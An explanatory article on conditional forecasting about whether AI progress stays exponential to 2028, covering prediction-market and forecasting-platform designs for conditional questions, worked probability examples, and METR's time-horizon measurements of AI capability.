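# Conditional forecasting on the pace of AI: how to ask what happens if progress stays exponential

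## What a conditional forecast about AI progress asks

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another event happens. For illustration, an unconditional forecast might give US growth a 30% chance of averaging above 3% in 2029 and 2030, while a conditional forecast might put the chance at 44% if AI progress stays on its exponential trend to the end of 2028. The condition matters because people disagree widely about how fast AI will improve, and any forecast of growth or employment depends on an assumption about that pace, whether or not the forecaster states it.

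### Where the probabilities come from

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts on future events. Radde (2026), in *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket*, put trading on the 2026 US midterm elections at $2.7 billion across Kalshi and Polymarket, compared with $8.5 billion for the 2024 elections.

The standard contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing if it does not. *The CFTC, Prediction Markets and Event Contracts*, from the law firm Dechert, gives the example of a trader who pays $0.75 for a contract on more than 8 inches of snow falling on New York City on March 15, 2026. If 10 inches fall, the trader collects $1, for a profit of $0.25. If 8 inches or less falls, the trader loses the $0.75. If the trader believes the probability of more than 8 inches is p, the expected gain in dollars is p × 0.25 − (1 − p) × 0.75, which simplifies to p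 − 0.75. A trader therefore expects to profit by buying at this price if p is above 75%, and by selling if it is lower.

That settles what a price means to a single trader. Whether the price of a whole market matches what its traders believe on average is a harder matter, and in 2004 the economist Charles Manski objected that nobody had given a logical basis for reading it that way. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, supplied one. Suppose a trader has wealth y, gives the event probability q and faces a price π. Suppose also that traders value money logarithmically, so that an extra dollar matters less to the rich than to the poor. The number of contracts that then serves the trader best is

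x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π)).

Each trader buys when their belief q is above the price π and sells when it is below, in proportion to the gap. The market clears when purchases equal sales. If rich and poor traders hold the same spread of beliefs, this happens only when the gaps q − π average zero, so the price equals the mean of q. Otherwise, the price is an average that gives more weight to wealthier traders' beliefs.

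Manski had assumed traders who are indifferent to risk and stake everything they own. At a price of $0.33, each buyer can buy twice as many contracts as an equally rich seller can back, so the market clears only when sellers outnumber buyers two to one. The price therefore shows only that a third of the traders think the event likelier than 33%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat this as the extreme case. With more usual attitudes to risk, and beliefs spread over a range of ten percentage points, they calculated that price and mean belief typically differ by less than one point, with the largest gaps near $0 and $1. On the eve of the 2004 presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost $0.55, while about 62% of poll respondents thought Bush the likelier winner. These numbers are compatible because the poll measured how many people thought Bush would probably win, while the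 price also reflected how probable they thought it was. Under every set of assumptions Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried, the average belief that fitted both numbers was close to 55%.

On a forecasting platform, each user enters a probability instead of trading. The site combines the probabilities into a community forecast and scores each user for accuracy once the result is known. One such platform, Metaculus, introduced paired conditional questions in February 2023 (Metaculus, 2023).

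An expert survey questions people picked for their knowledge or their record. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the US public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questionnaire took eight hours on average. The researchers paid participants for their time and gave prizes for the best written reasoning, so none of the money depended on being right, which is a weakness compared with a market. But a survey can ask about 2050, or about a situation that will probably never arise, without tying up anyone's money.

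### An illustration with four futures

In an invented example, X is the event that AI progress stays on its exponential trend to the end of 2028, meaning roughly that some agreed measure of AI capability keeps doubling at regular intervals. Y is the event that US GDP growth averages above 3% in 2029 and 2030. X is the condition, which Metaculus calls the "parent" question, and Y is the outcome, which it calls the "child" question.

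Three percent annual growth is a high threshold. Karger and colleagues report that government agencies and private forecasters typically expect about 2.0% a year over the medium run, and that the median economist in their own survey expected 2.5%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, reports that the United States last had a ten-year stretch of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001.

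X may or may not happen, and so may Y, which makes four possible futures. Suppose a forecaster called Ruth gives them these probabilities:

| | Growth above 3% (Y) | Growth of 3% or less (not Y) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stays on trend (X) | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| AI leaves the trend (not X) | 0.08 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The top row adds up to P(X) = 0.50. The left column adds up to P(Y) = 0.30, which is Ruth's unconditional forecast of high growth.

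To get the conditional probability P(Y|X), read "the probability of Y given X", ignore the row in which AI leaves the trend. Out of 100 equally likely futures, AI stays on trend in 50, and growth tops 3% in 22 of those 50. Hence

P(Y|X) = P(X and Y) / P(X) = 0.22 / 0.50 = 0.44.

The same step for the other row gives P(Y|not X) = 0.08 / 0.50 = 0.16. A branch is one way the condition can turn out, together with the forecast of the outcome in that case. The forecasts from the two branches make a conditional pair.

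P(Y|X) is different from P(X and Y), the probability that both things happen, which here is only 0.22. The joint probability also depends on whether AI stays on the trend, so it can never exceed P(X), however closely growth follows AI. It isn't enough to work out the conditional, either. Here 0.22 is 0.50 × 0.44, but it is also 0.25 × 0.88, which would describe someone who doubts the trend will last but is nearly sure of high growth if it does. Parlays are bets on conjunctions, paying only if every one of several events happens. They were involved in about $68 billion of the roughly $142 billion traded on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings*. Markets have been slower to experiment with true conditionals. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, attributes this to the nuisance of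 refunding everyone when the condition fails and to customers who would rather bet on sports.

The other common mistake is to reverse the conditional. P(X|Y) is 0.22 / 0.30, or about 0.73. This is the probability that AI stayed on trend, given to someone in 2031 who knows only that growth was high. Ruth can consistently hold both this and her P(Y|X) of 0.44, because AI stays on trend in most of her high-growth futures, but fewer than half of all her on-trend futures have high growth.

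Weighting each branch by its probability recovers the unconditional forecast:

P(Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) + P(not X) × P(Y|not X) = 0.50 × 0.44 + 0.50 × 0.16 = 0.30.

This is the law of total probability, and it implies that P(Y) must lie between the two conditional probabilities. Someone who gives high growth (Y) a 30% chance overall, 44% if AI stays on trend (X) and 35% if it does not, has made a mistake. On an exchange, other traders can profit from such mistakes. Suppose "X and Y" sells for $0.22, "Y without X" for $0.08, and plain Y for $0.35. A trader can sell Y, buy the other two for $0.30, and keep the $0.05 difference whatever happens. If growth is high, the trader owes $1 on Y but collects $1 from whichever of the other two contracts came true, and if growth is low, none of the contracts pays out.

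Surveys have no traders to correct inconsistent forecasts, so researchers have to look for the errors themselves. Karger and colleagues asked for growth forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress as well as overall, checked whether each person's answers were consistent, and wrote back to those whose answers were not. As a group, the economists' forecasts were fairly consistent. On average they gave the three scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, and their median growth forecasts for 2025–2029 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3%. The weighted sum is about 2.5%, the same as their median unconditional forecast. This match was not guaranteed, because the law of total probability applies to one person's probabilities, not to medians taken across many people.

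### What the condition brings into view

Forecasts of AI's economic effects are, as Karger and colleagues put it, unavoidably joint forecasts: they mix a view of how capable AI will become with a view of what capable AI does to an economy. A single number for P(Y) cannot show which view is doing the work. Give Ruth two colleagues, also invented, who agree with her that high growth has a 30% chance:

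| Forecaster | Chance that AI stays on trend | Chance of high growth if it does | Chance of high growth if it does not | Overall chance of high growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Omar | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Lena | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Omar thinks continued exponential progress makes high growth less likely, perhaps because he expects AI to push people out of work faster than the economy can adapt. Some economists in the survey likewise raised a mass exit from the workforce, or social unrest, as possible drags on GDP if AI advances rapidly. Lena doubts the trend will last but expects a great deal from it if it does. All three would appear to agree on a questionnaire that covered only the overall chance of high growth.

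People can also agree on both branches and still reach different overall forecasts. Someone who shares Ruth's branches but is 90% sure that AI will stay on trend arrives at 0.90 × 0.44 + 0.10 × 0.16, or about 41%, compared with Ruth's 30%. Their forecasts for the economy differ only because they disagree about how likely AI is to stay on trend, so evidence on how firms adopt new technology would not settle their disagreement.

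Researchers dispute which kind of disagreement is larger among real experts. Cunningham (2025) argued that forecasters differ mainly about the future of AI and much less about the economics. Karger and colleagues could test this because they had asked for forecasts under each scenario. The economists they surveyed disagreed more about what a given level of AI would do than about the future of AI itself. Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have pictured somewhat different technologies under the same scenario label, which would make the disagreement about effects look larger than it is.

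Metaculus gave much the same reason for introducing its conditional pairs. In its example, two people might agree on the future market share of Microsoft's Bing and the future value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, but disagree about how the two are related. When the platform asked about both branches, its community gave Alphabet a 56% chance of falling below $1 trillion if Bing reached 5% of the market and a 44% chance if it did not. Users can debate the twelve-point gap, and the platform can later score the forecast for the branch that comes true.

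People who have to make decisions want conditional forecasts because every decision already contains one. In *Possible Worlds Series*, amanda@ought made this point when the research organization Ought posted a set of paired questions on Metaculus, using the example of a firm that moves offices with some idea of how long its employees will then spend commuting. If a treasury draws up one budget for a world in which AI stays on trend and another for a world in which it does not, it needs Ruth's 44% and 16% and has little use for her 30%.

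Forecasters do not always give both branches. At the end of 2024, a question in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* asked whether, if human-level AI is developed, world GDP would grow by at least 30% in any of the following 15 years. The 166 people who had answered put the chance at 59%. Such a figure does not measure how likely the condition is, just as Ruth could cut her probability for X from 50% to 5% without changing her 44%. It also does not show what the condition would cause, since a long investment boom, for example, could both keep AI on its trend and raise growth by itself.

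## How markets and platforms price a condition

A contract on high growth alone would sell for 0.30, Ruth's overall probability, and its price wouldn't show her conditional probability of 0.44. To price the conditional, traders need a bet that counts only if AI stays on trend. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti used such a bet to define conditional probability in *La prévision* (1937).

### The called-off bet

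The buyer of a called-off bet on Y given X wins $1 if both happen and loses the price paid if X happens without Y. If X does not happen, the buyer gets the price back. Suppose Ruth can buy one at price c. By her probabilities she gains 1 − c with probability 0.22, loses c with probability 0.28, and breaks even otherwise. Her expected gain is

0.22 × (1 − c) − 0.28 × c = 0.22 − 0.50c,

which is zero when c = 0.44. With other numbers the expected gain is P(X and Y) − c × P(X), so the fair price is always P(X and Y) / P(X), which is P(Y|X).

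The refund is essential because a contract that pays either $1 or nothing in each of the four futures can't replace it. To be a bet on Y given X, such a contract must pay in "X and Y" and not in "X without Y", which leaves open only whether it pays in each of the two futures where AI leaves the trend. Depending on which of those two pay, Ruth's fair price is 0.22, 0.30, 0.64 or 0.72, none of which equals her probability of Y given X, 0.44. Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* (2004) gives a short version of David Lewis's general proof from 1976 that no statement that is simply true or false in every future can be relied on to have P(Y|X) as its probability. De Finetti's answer, as Baratgin describes it in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals*, was to give "if X, then Y" a third value, void, when X is false.

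So far the fair price rests on Ruth's own expectations. A second argument, which Jeffrey credits to de Finetti, needs no expectations at all. Suppose X trades at 0.50 and "X and Y" at 0.22, but the called-off bet trades at 0.50 instead of 0.44. A trader makes three trades at once:

| Trade | Cash now | X and Y | X without Y | Not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell one called-off bet | +0.50 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |
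| Buy one contract on "X and Y" | −0.22 | +1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| Sell half a contract on X | +0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Total | +0.53 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

The trader takes in 53 cents and pays out 50 whatever happens, for a profit of 3 cents. In general, the profit is c × P(X) − P(X and Y), which here is 0.25 − 0.22. If the called-off bet is priced too low, the reverse trades make a profit, such as 2 cents at a price of 0.40.

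Philosophers call this a Dutch book argument, and they dispute what it proves about a person's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* lists several objections: someone with inconsistent beliefs can refuse to bet, may never meet a clever bookmaker, and could as easily end up on the winning side. These objections are much weaker on an exchange, where anyone can trade at a posted price. But the argument works there only if all three contracts trade and fees total less than 3 cents. It also requires only that the three prices be consistent with each other. If 0.22 and 0.50 are both poor estimates, a called-off bet at 0.44 is consistent with them and just as poor.

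Jeffrey insists that the ratio is not the definition of a conditional probability. People can be confident that a coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads if someone tosses it, without assigning a particular probability to the toss. Similarly, an economist can forecast growth if AI stays on trend while having no opinion on whether it will.

If X happens, then at the end of 2028 the called-off bet becomes an ordinary bet on growth. Suppose Ruth prices it at 0.44 today but plans to drop to 0.40 on learning that AI stayed on trend. A bookmaker can then guarantee that she loses 2 cents. The bookmaker sells her the called-off bet for 44 cents and, for 2 cents more, a side bet that pays 4 cents if X happens. If X fails, she gets her 44 cents back and loses the other 2. If X happens, she collects 4 cents and sells the main bet back for 40, so she again loses 2. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy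 reports, Bas van Fraassen pointed out that this works only if she commits to the plan in advance. It also assumes that she learns only X. By the end of 2028 she will also know how the economy has done, so a different price then would not show that today's was wrong.

### Refund markets

The most direct design is a market on Y whose organizer undoes every trade if X fails. Someone who buys at 44 cents gains 56 cents if X and Y both happen, loses 44 cents if X happens without Y, and gets the money back if X fails. On Manifold, a site where people trade play money called mana, users call this refund an "N/A" resolution.

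*Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (Bailey, 2025) points out that a platform offering called-off contracts has to freeze traders' profits until the condition resolves. In the running example, a trader pays $44 for 100 contracts and sells them for $60 when the price reaches 0.60. The trader keeps the $16 profit only if AI stays on trend, because otherwise the platform has to reverse both trades. If the trader has already withdrawn and spent the money, the platform has to recover it from them. To avoid this, the platform freezes the profit until the end of 2028, and traders who can't use their gains have less reason to trade. Alexander blamed this nuisance for the scarcity of conditional markets.

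Conditional markets are also less liquid because each branch needs its own market, and a trader who expects a refund has little reason to study the branch or correct its price.

### Joint contracts

Bailey's alternative drops the refund and sells four contracts, one for each future. At Ruth's probabilities, they cost $0.22, $0.28, $0.08 and $0.42. Exactly one pays $1. Anyone can compute P(Y|X), which has no contract of its own, by dividing the price of "X and Y" by the combined price of the two contracts for futures in which X happens: 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.28) = 0.44.

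A trader who wants the payoffs of a called-off bet can assemble them:

| Holding | Cost | X and Y | X without Y | Not X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 contract on "X and Y" | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.44 of each contract in which X fails | 0.22 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Total | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.44 |

The second row supplies the refund, which the trader has now bought in advance from other traders, so the profit is no longer frozen. The trader who put in $44 and saw the conditional price rise to 0.60 can close the position by spending another $40 on the opposite bet, built in the same way. The combined holdings include 84 complete sets of the four contracts, which the platform redeems for $84, exactly the amount spent. That leaves 16 contracts that pay $1 each if AI stays on trend. If X still trades at 0.50, the trader can sell them for $8 without waiting for 2028.

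Traders can also keep related prices consistent. In the comments on Bailey's post, Manifold user EvanDaniel describes a program that looks for sets of contracts of which exactly one must pay, such as "X and Y", "X without Y" and "not X". The program buys the whole set whenever the contracts together cost less than a dollar. He reports that the hard part was reproducing the site's cost calculations.

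The design works poorly when the condition is unlikely. If X trades at 5 cents and the probability of Y given X is 44%, the joint contract is worth 2.2 cents. On an exchange that quotes whole cents, a price of 2 cents implies a conditional probability of 40%, and a price of 3 cents implies 60%. Bailey concedes that an unlikely branch might also attract too little money, and suggests that separate market makers could supply it.

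Real-money exchanges have sold joint contracts in large numbers since 2025, almost entirely on sports. Kalshi began testing them on selected football games in September 2025 and opened them to all users about three months later, according to RotoGrinders' *Kalshi Fully Launches Combos Feature for Parlay-Style Prediction Markets*. That November, it notified its regulator of joint contracts on political and economic outcomes. One example in O'Boyle (2025), *Kalshi Self-Certifies To Offer Politics, Economics Parlays*, is a contract that pays if the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates and inflation then rises above 3%. Dividing its price by the price of a contract on the rate cut alone would give a conditional forecast, the probability that inflation rises above 3% if the Fed cuts rates. Polymarket's offshore site began offering joint contracts on June 10, 2026, at the start of the soccer World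 Cup, according to O'Boyle (2026), *Polymarket Test-Launches Parlays On US Exchange, Months After Self-Certifying Them*. Its regulated US exchange opened contracts combining up to ten events to ordinary customers that August, according to InGame.

These products would be a poor source of conditional forecasts about AI. Kalshi's help page *Combos* explains that events typically become eligible near their start, which suits a football game better than a growth figure for 2030. There is also no standing joint price to divide by the price of the condition, because users must request a quote, and trading firms may not answer. *How Combos Work* says that on Polymarket the firms have 400 milliseconds to name a price and the user has ten seconds to accept the best one. O'Boyle adds that casual users can usually buy only the "yes" side, which typically loses money. If buyers typically lose, the quotes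 are above fair value, and a conditional computed from them is too high. Selling the joint contract would correct this, but that trade is open mainly to firms that connect their own software to the exchange.

A buyer of "X and Y" puts up 22 cents and a seller 78. Both may have to wait until 2031 for the growth figures, but Kalshi can settle a joint contract at zero as soon as one of its events fails, so if AI leaves the trend, the seller gets paid about two years sooner. Kalshi avoids refunds even where a sports bettor might expect one. If an athlete never enters the game, Kalshi generally settles that part of the contract at its last fair price. If that price is 0.70 and every other part wins, the whole contract pays 70 cents.

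### Split tokens

In a third design, a trader deposits $1 and receives two tokens. The "if X" dollar pays $1 if AI stays on trend and nothing if it does not, and the "if not X" dollar does the reverse. Anyone who holds one of each can exchange the pair for $1 at any time.

Traders then buy and sell growth contracts inside each branch, using that branch's dollars. A contract on high growth costs 0.44 "if X" dollars, so the conditional probability can be read from the price without any division. Someone who deposits $44 can spend the 44 "if X" dollars on 100 such contracts and keep the 44 "if not X" dollars. This pays $100 if X and Y happen, nothing if X happens without Y, and $44 if X fails, the same as 100 called-off bets. The trader can also spend the 44 "if not X" dollars, which buy 275 high-growth contracts if the price in that branch is 0.16. One deposit of $44 then backs a full-sized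 bet in each branch, because only one of the two bets can count. Profits stay in the branch that produced them, so a trader who wants real dollars before 2028 has to find a buyer for the leftover "if X" dollars.

Polymarket's technology contains the first half of this design. Its users can split a dollar of collateral into a YES and a NO token on any event and merge the pair again, and Polymarket extends this to joint contracts. A YES token on X is in effect an "if X" dollar. Polymarket lacks the second half, a place to trade growth contracts priced in those tokens. MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain that uses markets to decide on proposals, has used the full design, with "pass" and "fail" versions of each dollar. The drawback is that the design divides liquidity, since each branch needs its own buyers and sellers.

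### Combinatorial markets with an automated market maker

Two yes-or-no events have four possible combined outcomes, and twenty have more than a million. *An experimental test of combinatorial information markets* (Ledyard, Hanson and Ishikida, 2009) defines a full combinatorial market as one where people can trade on any combination of values, including any conditional or joint probability. Matching buyers with sellers is impractical at that scale, because two people would have to want opposite sides of the same obscure bet.

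Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, replaces the second trader with a formula. A sponsor funds an automated market maker, which always offers to trade. If it has sold qᵢ contracts paying $1 in future i, its price for that future is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / [exp(q₁/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b)].

Buying a contract raises its price and lowers the others, and the prices always add up to 1. The sponsor picks the constant b, and the larger it is, the more money it takes to move a price. If future i happens, a trader who moved its price from pᵢ to pᵢ′ has a net gain of b × ln(pᵢ′/pᵢ), which is a loss if the trader lowered the price.

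Suppose b is $100 and all four futures start at 0.25, so that P(X) = 0.50 and P(Y|X) = 0.50. Ruth thinks the conditional should be 0.44. She moves "X and Y" to 0.22 and "X without Y" to 0.28, and leaves the other two prices unchanged. If X and Y happen, she loses 100 × ln(0.22/0.25), or $12.78. If X happens without Y, she gains $11.33. If X fails, she breaks even, because those prices have not moved. Her trade is a called-off bet that needs no refund procedure, and by her own probabilities its expected value is 36 cents.

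P(X) is still 0.50 after her trade. Hanson proved that under the logarithmic rule, a bet on A given B never changes the probability of B, and that no other rule has this property when there are three or more possible outcomes. Someone who knows about growth but nothing about AI can therefore correct the conditional forecast without changing the forecast for AI.

The sponsor pays for the liquidity, and the total depends only on the first and last prices, not on the number of trades between them. Starting from equal prices, the most the sponsor can lose is b × ln n, or $138.63 with four futures. Separate markets on X and Y would have the same combined maximum loss, at $69.31 each, so adding the conditionals doesn't increase the sponsor's risk. With twenty events, which have more than a million combinations, the maximum loss is $1,386. Traders must also be able to cover their own losses. Wang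 and Pfeiffer (2021) explain in *Securities Based Decision Markets* that in the version that sells contracts, the purchase price already covers the worst case. Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, looks for ways to let people use earlier bets as collateral for new ones, which would reduce the money a conditional bet ties up.

The main obstacle is computation. Each trade can change a vast number of linked prices, and Hanson notes that in the worst case the work grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016) describes two attempts to keep the work manageable with a Bayes net, a map of which events depend directly on which others. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded both. DAGGRE ran from September 2011 to May 2013, with about 100 claims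 on foreign affairs at a time and about 300 users a month. The team planned for ten times as many claims and users on its successor, SciCast, which covered science and technology. Neither project paid people for accuracy, so both are weak tests of what the design could do with money at stake. Manifold users have since built small versions by hand, including one to decide who should receive 1,000 mana. On Kalshi and Polymarket, by contrast, competing firms set the price of each joint contract, and no formula keeps the prices consistent.

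### Conditional pairs on a forecasting platform

Metaculus users stake no money, so there is nothing to refund. Ruth enters her two conditional forecasts, 0.44 and 0.16. Once the condition resolves, Metaculus discards the forecast for the branch that didn't happen and scores the other as it would any other forecast. Conditional pairs at first allowed only yes-or-no outcomes, but Metaculus later extended them to numbers and dates. The condition itself must still resolve Yes or No. Ruth could now give a probability distribution for growth in each branch, which would show whether she expects high growth to mean 3.1% or 8%.

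It may seem that a forecaster who will probably see one answer thrown away has no reason to take care over both. A proper scoring rule, one under which stating the true probability gives the best expected score, removes most of this worry. The Brier score is the standard example. It charges a penalty of (f − y)², where f is the forecast and y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. If Ruth enters f for the on-trend branch, the penalty she expects in that branch is

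0.44 × (1 − f)² + 0.56 × f² = (f − 0.44)² + 0.2464.

The last term is out of her hands, and the first is smallest when f = 0.44. The same algebra for the other branch, where she enters g, gives (g − 0.16)² + 0.1344. Before she knows which branch will occur, her total expected penalty is

0.50 × [(f − 0.44)² + 0.2464] + 0.50 × [(g − 0.16)² + 0.1344].

The chance of each branch only multiplies its bracket, so it doesn't change which answer is best, and Ruth does best by reporting what she believes in both branches. If she gives a distribution over growth rates, scoring her by the logarithm of the density she gave to the actual figure works the same way.

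The argument assumes that her forecasts change neither the chance of X nor what follows from it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to 1956 and shows that standard scoring rules generally fail without it. The assumption is reasonable for one user's guess about national growth, but much less so for a forecast that a government uses to choose a policy.

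The incentive also weakens as the condition becomes less likely. If Ruth enters 0.60 instead of 0.44, her expected penalty rises by 0.0128 when X has a 50% chance, but by only 0.0005 when it has a 2% chance. If X has no chance of occurring, the incentive disappears because every forecast has the same expected penalty. Boeken and colleagues therefore distinguish a forecast that is "observationally correct", meaning right for every condition that could occur, from one that is also right for conditions that could not.

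Even when both branches are live, only one can be scored. If AI stays on trend and growth is high, Ruth's forecast of 0.44 receives a penalty of 0.31 and her colleague Omar's 0.16 receives 0.71. They disagreed just as sharply about the chance of high growth if AI leaves the trend, which Ruth put at 0.16 and Omar at 0.44, but those forecasts will never be scored because that condition was not met.

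## What it means for AI progress to stay exponential

Refund markets, joint contracts and conditional pairs all need a ruling on whether X happened. So far X has meant that some agreed measure of AI capability keeps doubling at regular intervals to the end of 2028. Ruth's 44% is hard to interpret until someone specifies which measure has to double and how quickly, and the measures in use do not always move together.

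### Exponential growth and its rivals

A quantity grows exponentially if it always takes the same time to double, however large it already is. With starting value h₀ and doubling time d, its value at time t is

h(t) = h₀ · 2^(t/d).

Taking logarithms gives log₂ h(t) = log₂ h₀ + t/d, a straight line with slope 1/d. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same factor. Growth that is faster or slower than exponential appears as a curve.

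Linear growth adds the same amount every year, so each doubling takes longer than the last. In faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last. S-shaped (logistic) growth starts out looking exponential and then levels off below a ceiling. The following table uses invented numbers, in hours, to follow all four from the same start:

| Year | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential | S-shaped |
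|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 8.5 | 4 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 23.5 | 64 | 79 | 49 |
| 4 | 31 | 256 | 446 | 113 |

The exponential path doubles every six months. On the faster path, the doubling time shrinks from 6.7 months to 4.6, and the S-shaped path has a ceiling of 200 hours. One rough measurement in year 1 would rule out the linear path. The other three stay within 8% of one another until year 2, but by year 4 the highest is four times the lowest. A forecaster with data only up to year 2 would need very precise measurements to choose among them.

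### METR's time horizon

People who call AI progress exponential often have in mind a chart from METR, a research nonprofit. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind the chart, called the time horizon. A system's time horizon is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the system is expected to complete half the time.

To estimate it, the researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. Of these, 66 take a person seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and about 30 hours, and seven are eight-hour problems in machine-learning research. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the length of the task. Each AI system then tried each task about eight times. Finally, the researchers fitted a curve to each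 system's results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes and reached 80% success only on tasks of about 15 minutes. A β of about 1 fits both figures and implies success on 94% of four-minute tasks and 11% of eight-hour ones.

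Kwa and colleagues then plotted the logarithm of each horizon against the model's release date and fitted a straight line. Its slope gave a doubling time of 212 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. As Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the horizon estimates don't use release dates, so the exponential growth is an empirical finding. The method would also have shown a plateau if there had been one.

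A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, not to how long an AI system can work unattended. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, so the rate on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times also come from people new to the project, who can be much slower than those who know it. On some of METR's own internal software fixes, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code.

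### How the doubling time moved

In January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, bringing the total to 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives the doubling time in days before and after the change, with confidence intervals for some of the estimates. The last column converts the revised figure into growth per year.

| Models included | Original tasks | Revised tasks | Growth per year (revised) |
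|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 | 17-fold |

The figure for the whole record hardly moved, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the models released before 2023. But the later the starting date, the faster the growth, and the differences compound. Suppose the horizon was five hours at the start of 2026, about what METR measured for Claude Opus 4.5. By the end of 2028 it would reach 239 hours if it doubled every 196.5 days, 1,665 hours if every 130.8 days, and about 26,500 hours if every 88.6 days. At 167 working hours a month, those are tasks that take six weeks, ten months and 13 years. All three paths are exponential, so "AI stays on its exponential trend" could mean any of them.

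It isn't clear how much of the recent speed-up is real. The revised tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which by itself made the trend line steeper. METR acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects another artefact, because the one-step tasks and the longer ones are in effect two tests, and the longer ones probably separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply. Steady improvement would then look like an acceleration when the leading models moved from the one-step tasks to the longer ones, which is roughly what happened in 2024. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, treats the faster pace as real but predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) accounts for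 a sizable share of compute spending.

If the acceleration is real, growth since 2019 has been faster than exponential, and the line through the whole record predicts 2028 poorly. The data do little to settle whether it is real. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's revised results, and all four match the past about equally well. With a constant doubling time, the horizon reaches one month in September 2028, on average, and 125 years in July 2032. With one accelerating curve, the dates are November 2027 and December 2029. The S-shaped curve almost never reaches even one month.

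A METR researcher replied that data on models going back to 2019 would probably fit a constant doubling time, or something slightly faster, best. When the analyst refitted the curves to the longer record, they still fitted about equally well. In METR's own comparison of models released up to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that shoots up to infinity at a finite date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, but this is weaker evidence, since an S-shaped curve shows no slowdown in its early stages either. METR adds that tiny differences in the data from the rising part of the curve can produce very different estimates of its ceiling. METR's data are therefore strong evidence against linear growth but leave the other three shapes open.

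### Running out of long tasks

Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, which by March Cotra thought was much too conservative. The confidence interval was so wide because the model could already do most of METR's 228 tasks. Only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, relying on estimates for the rest. In May 2026, METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

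In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful.

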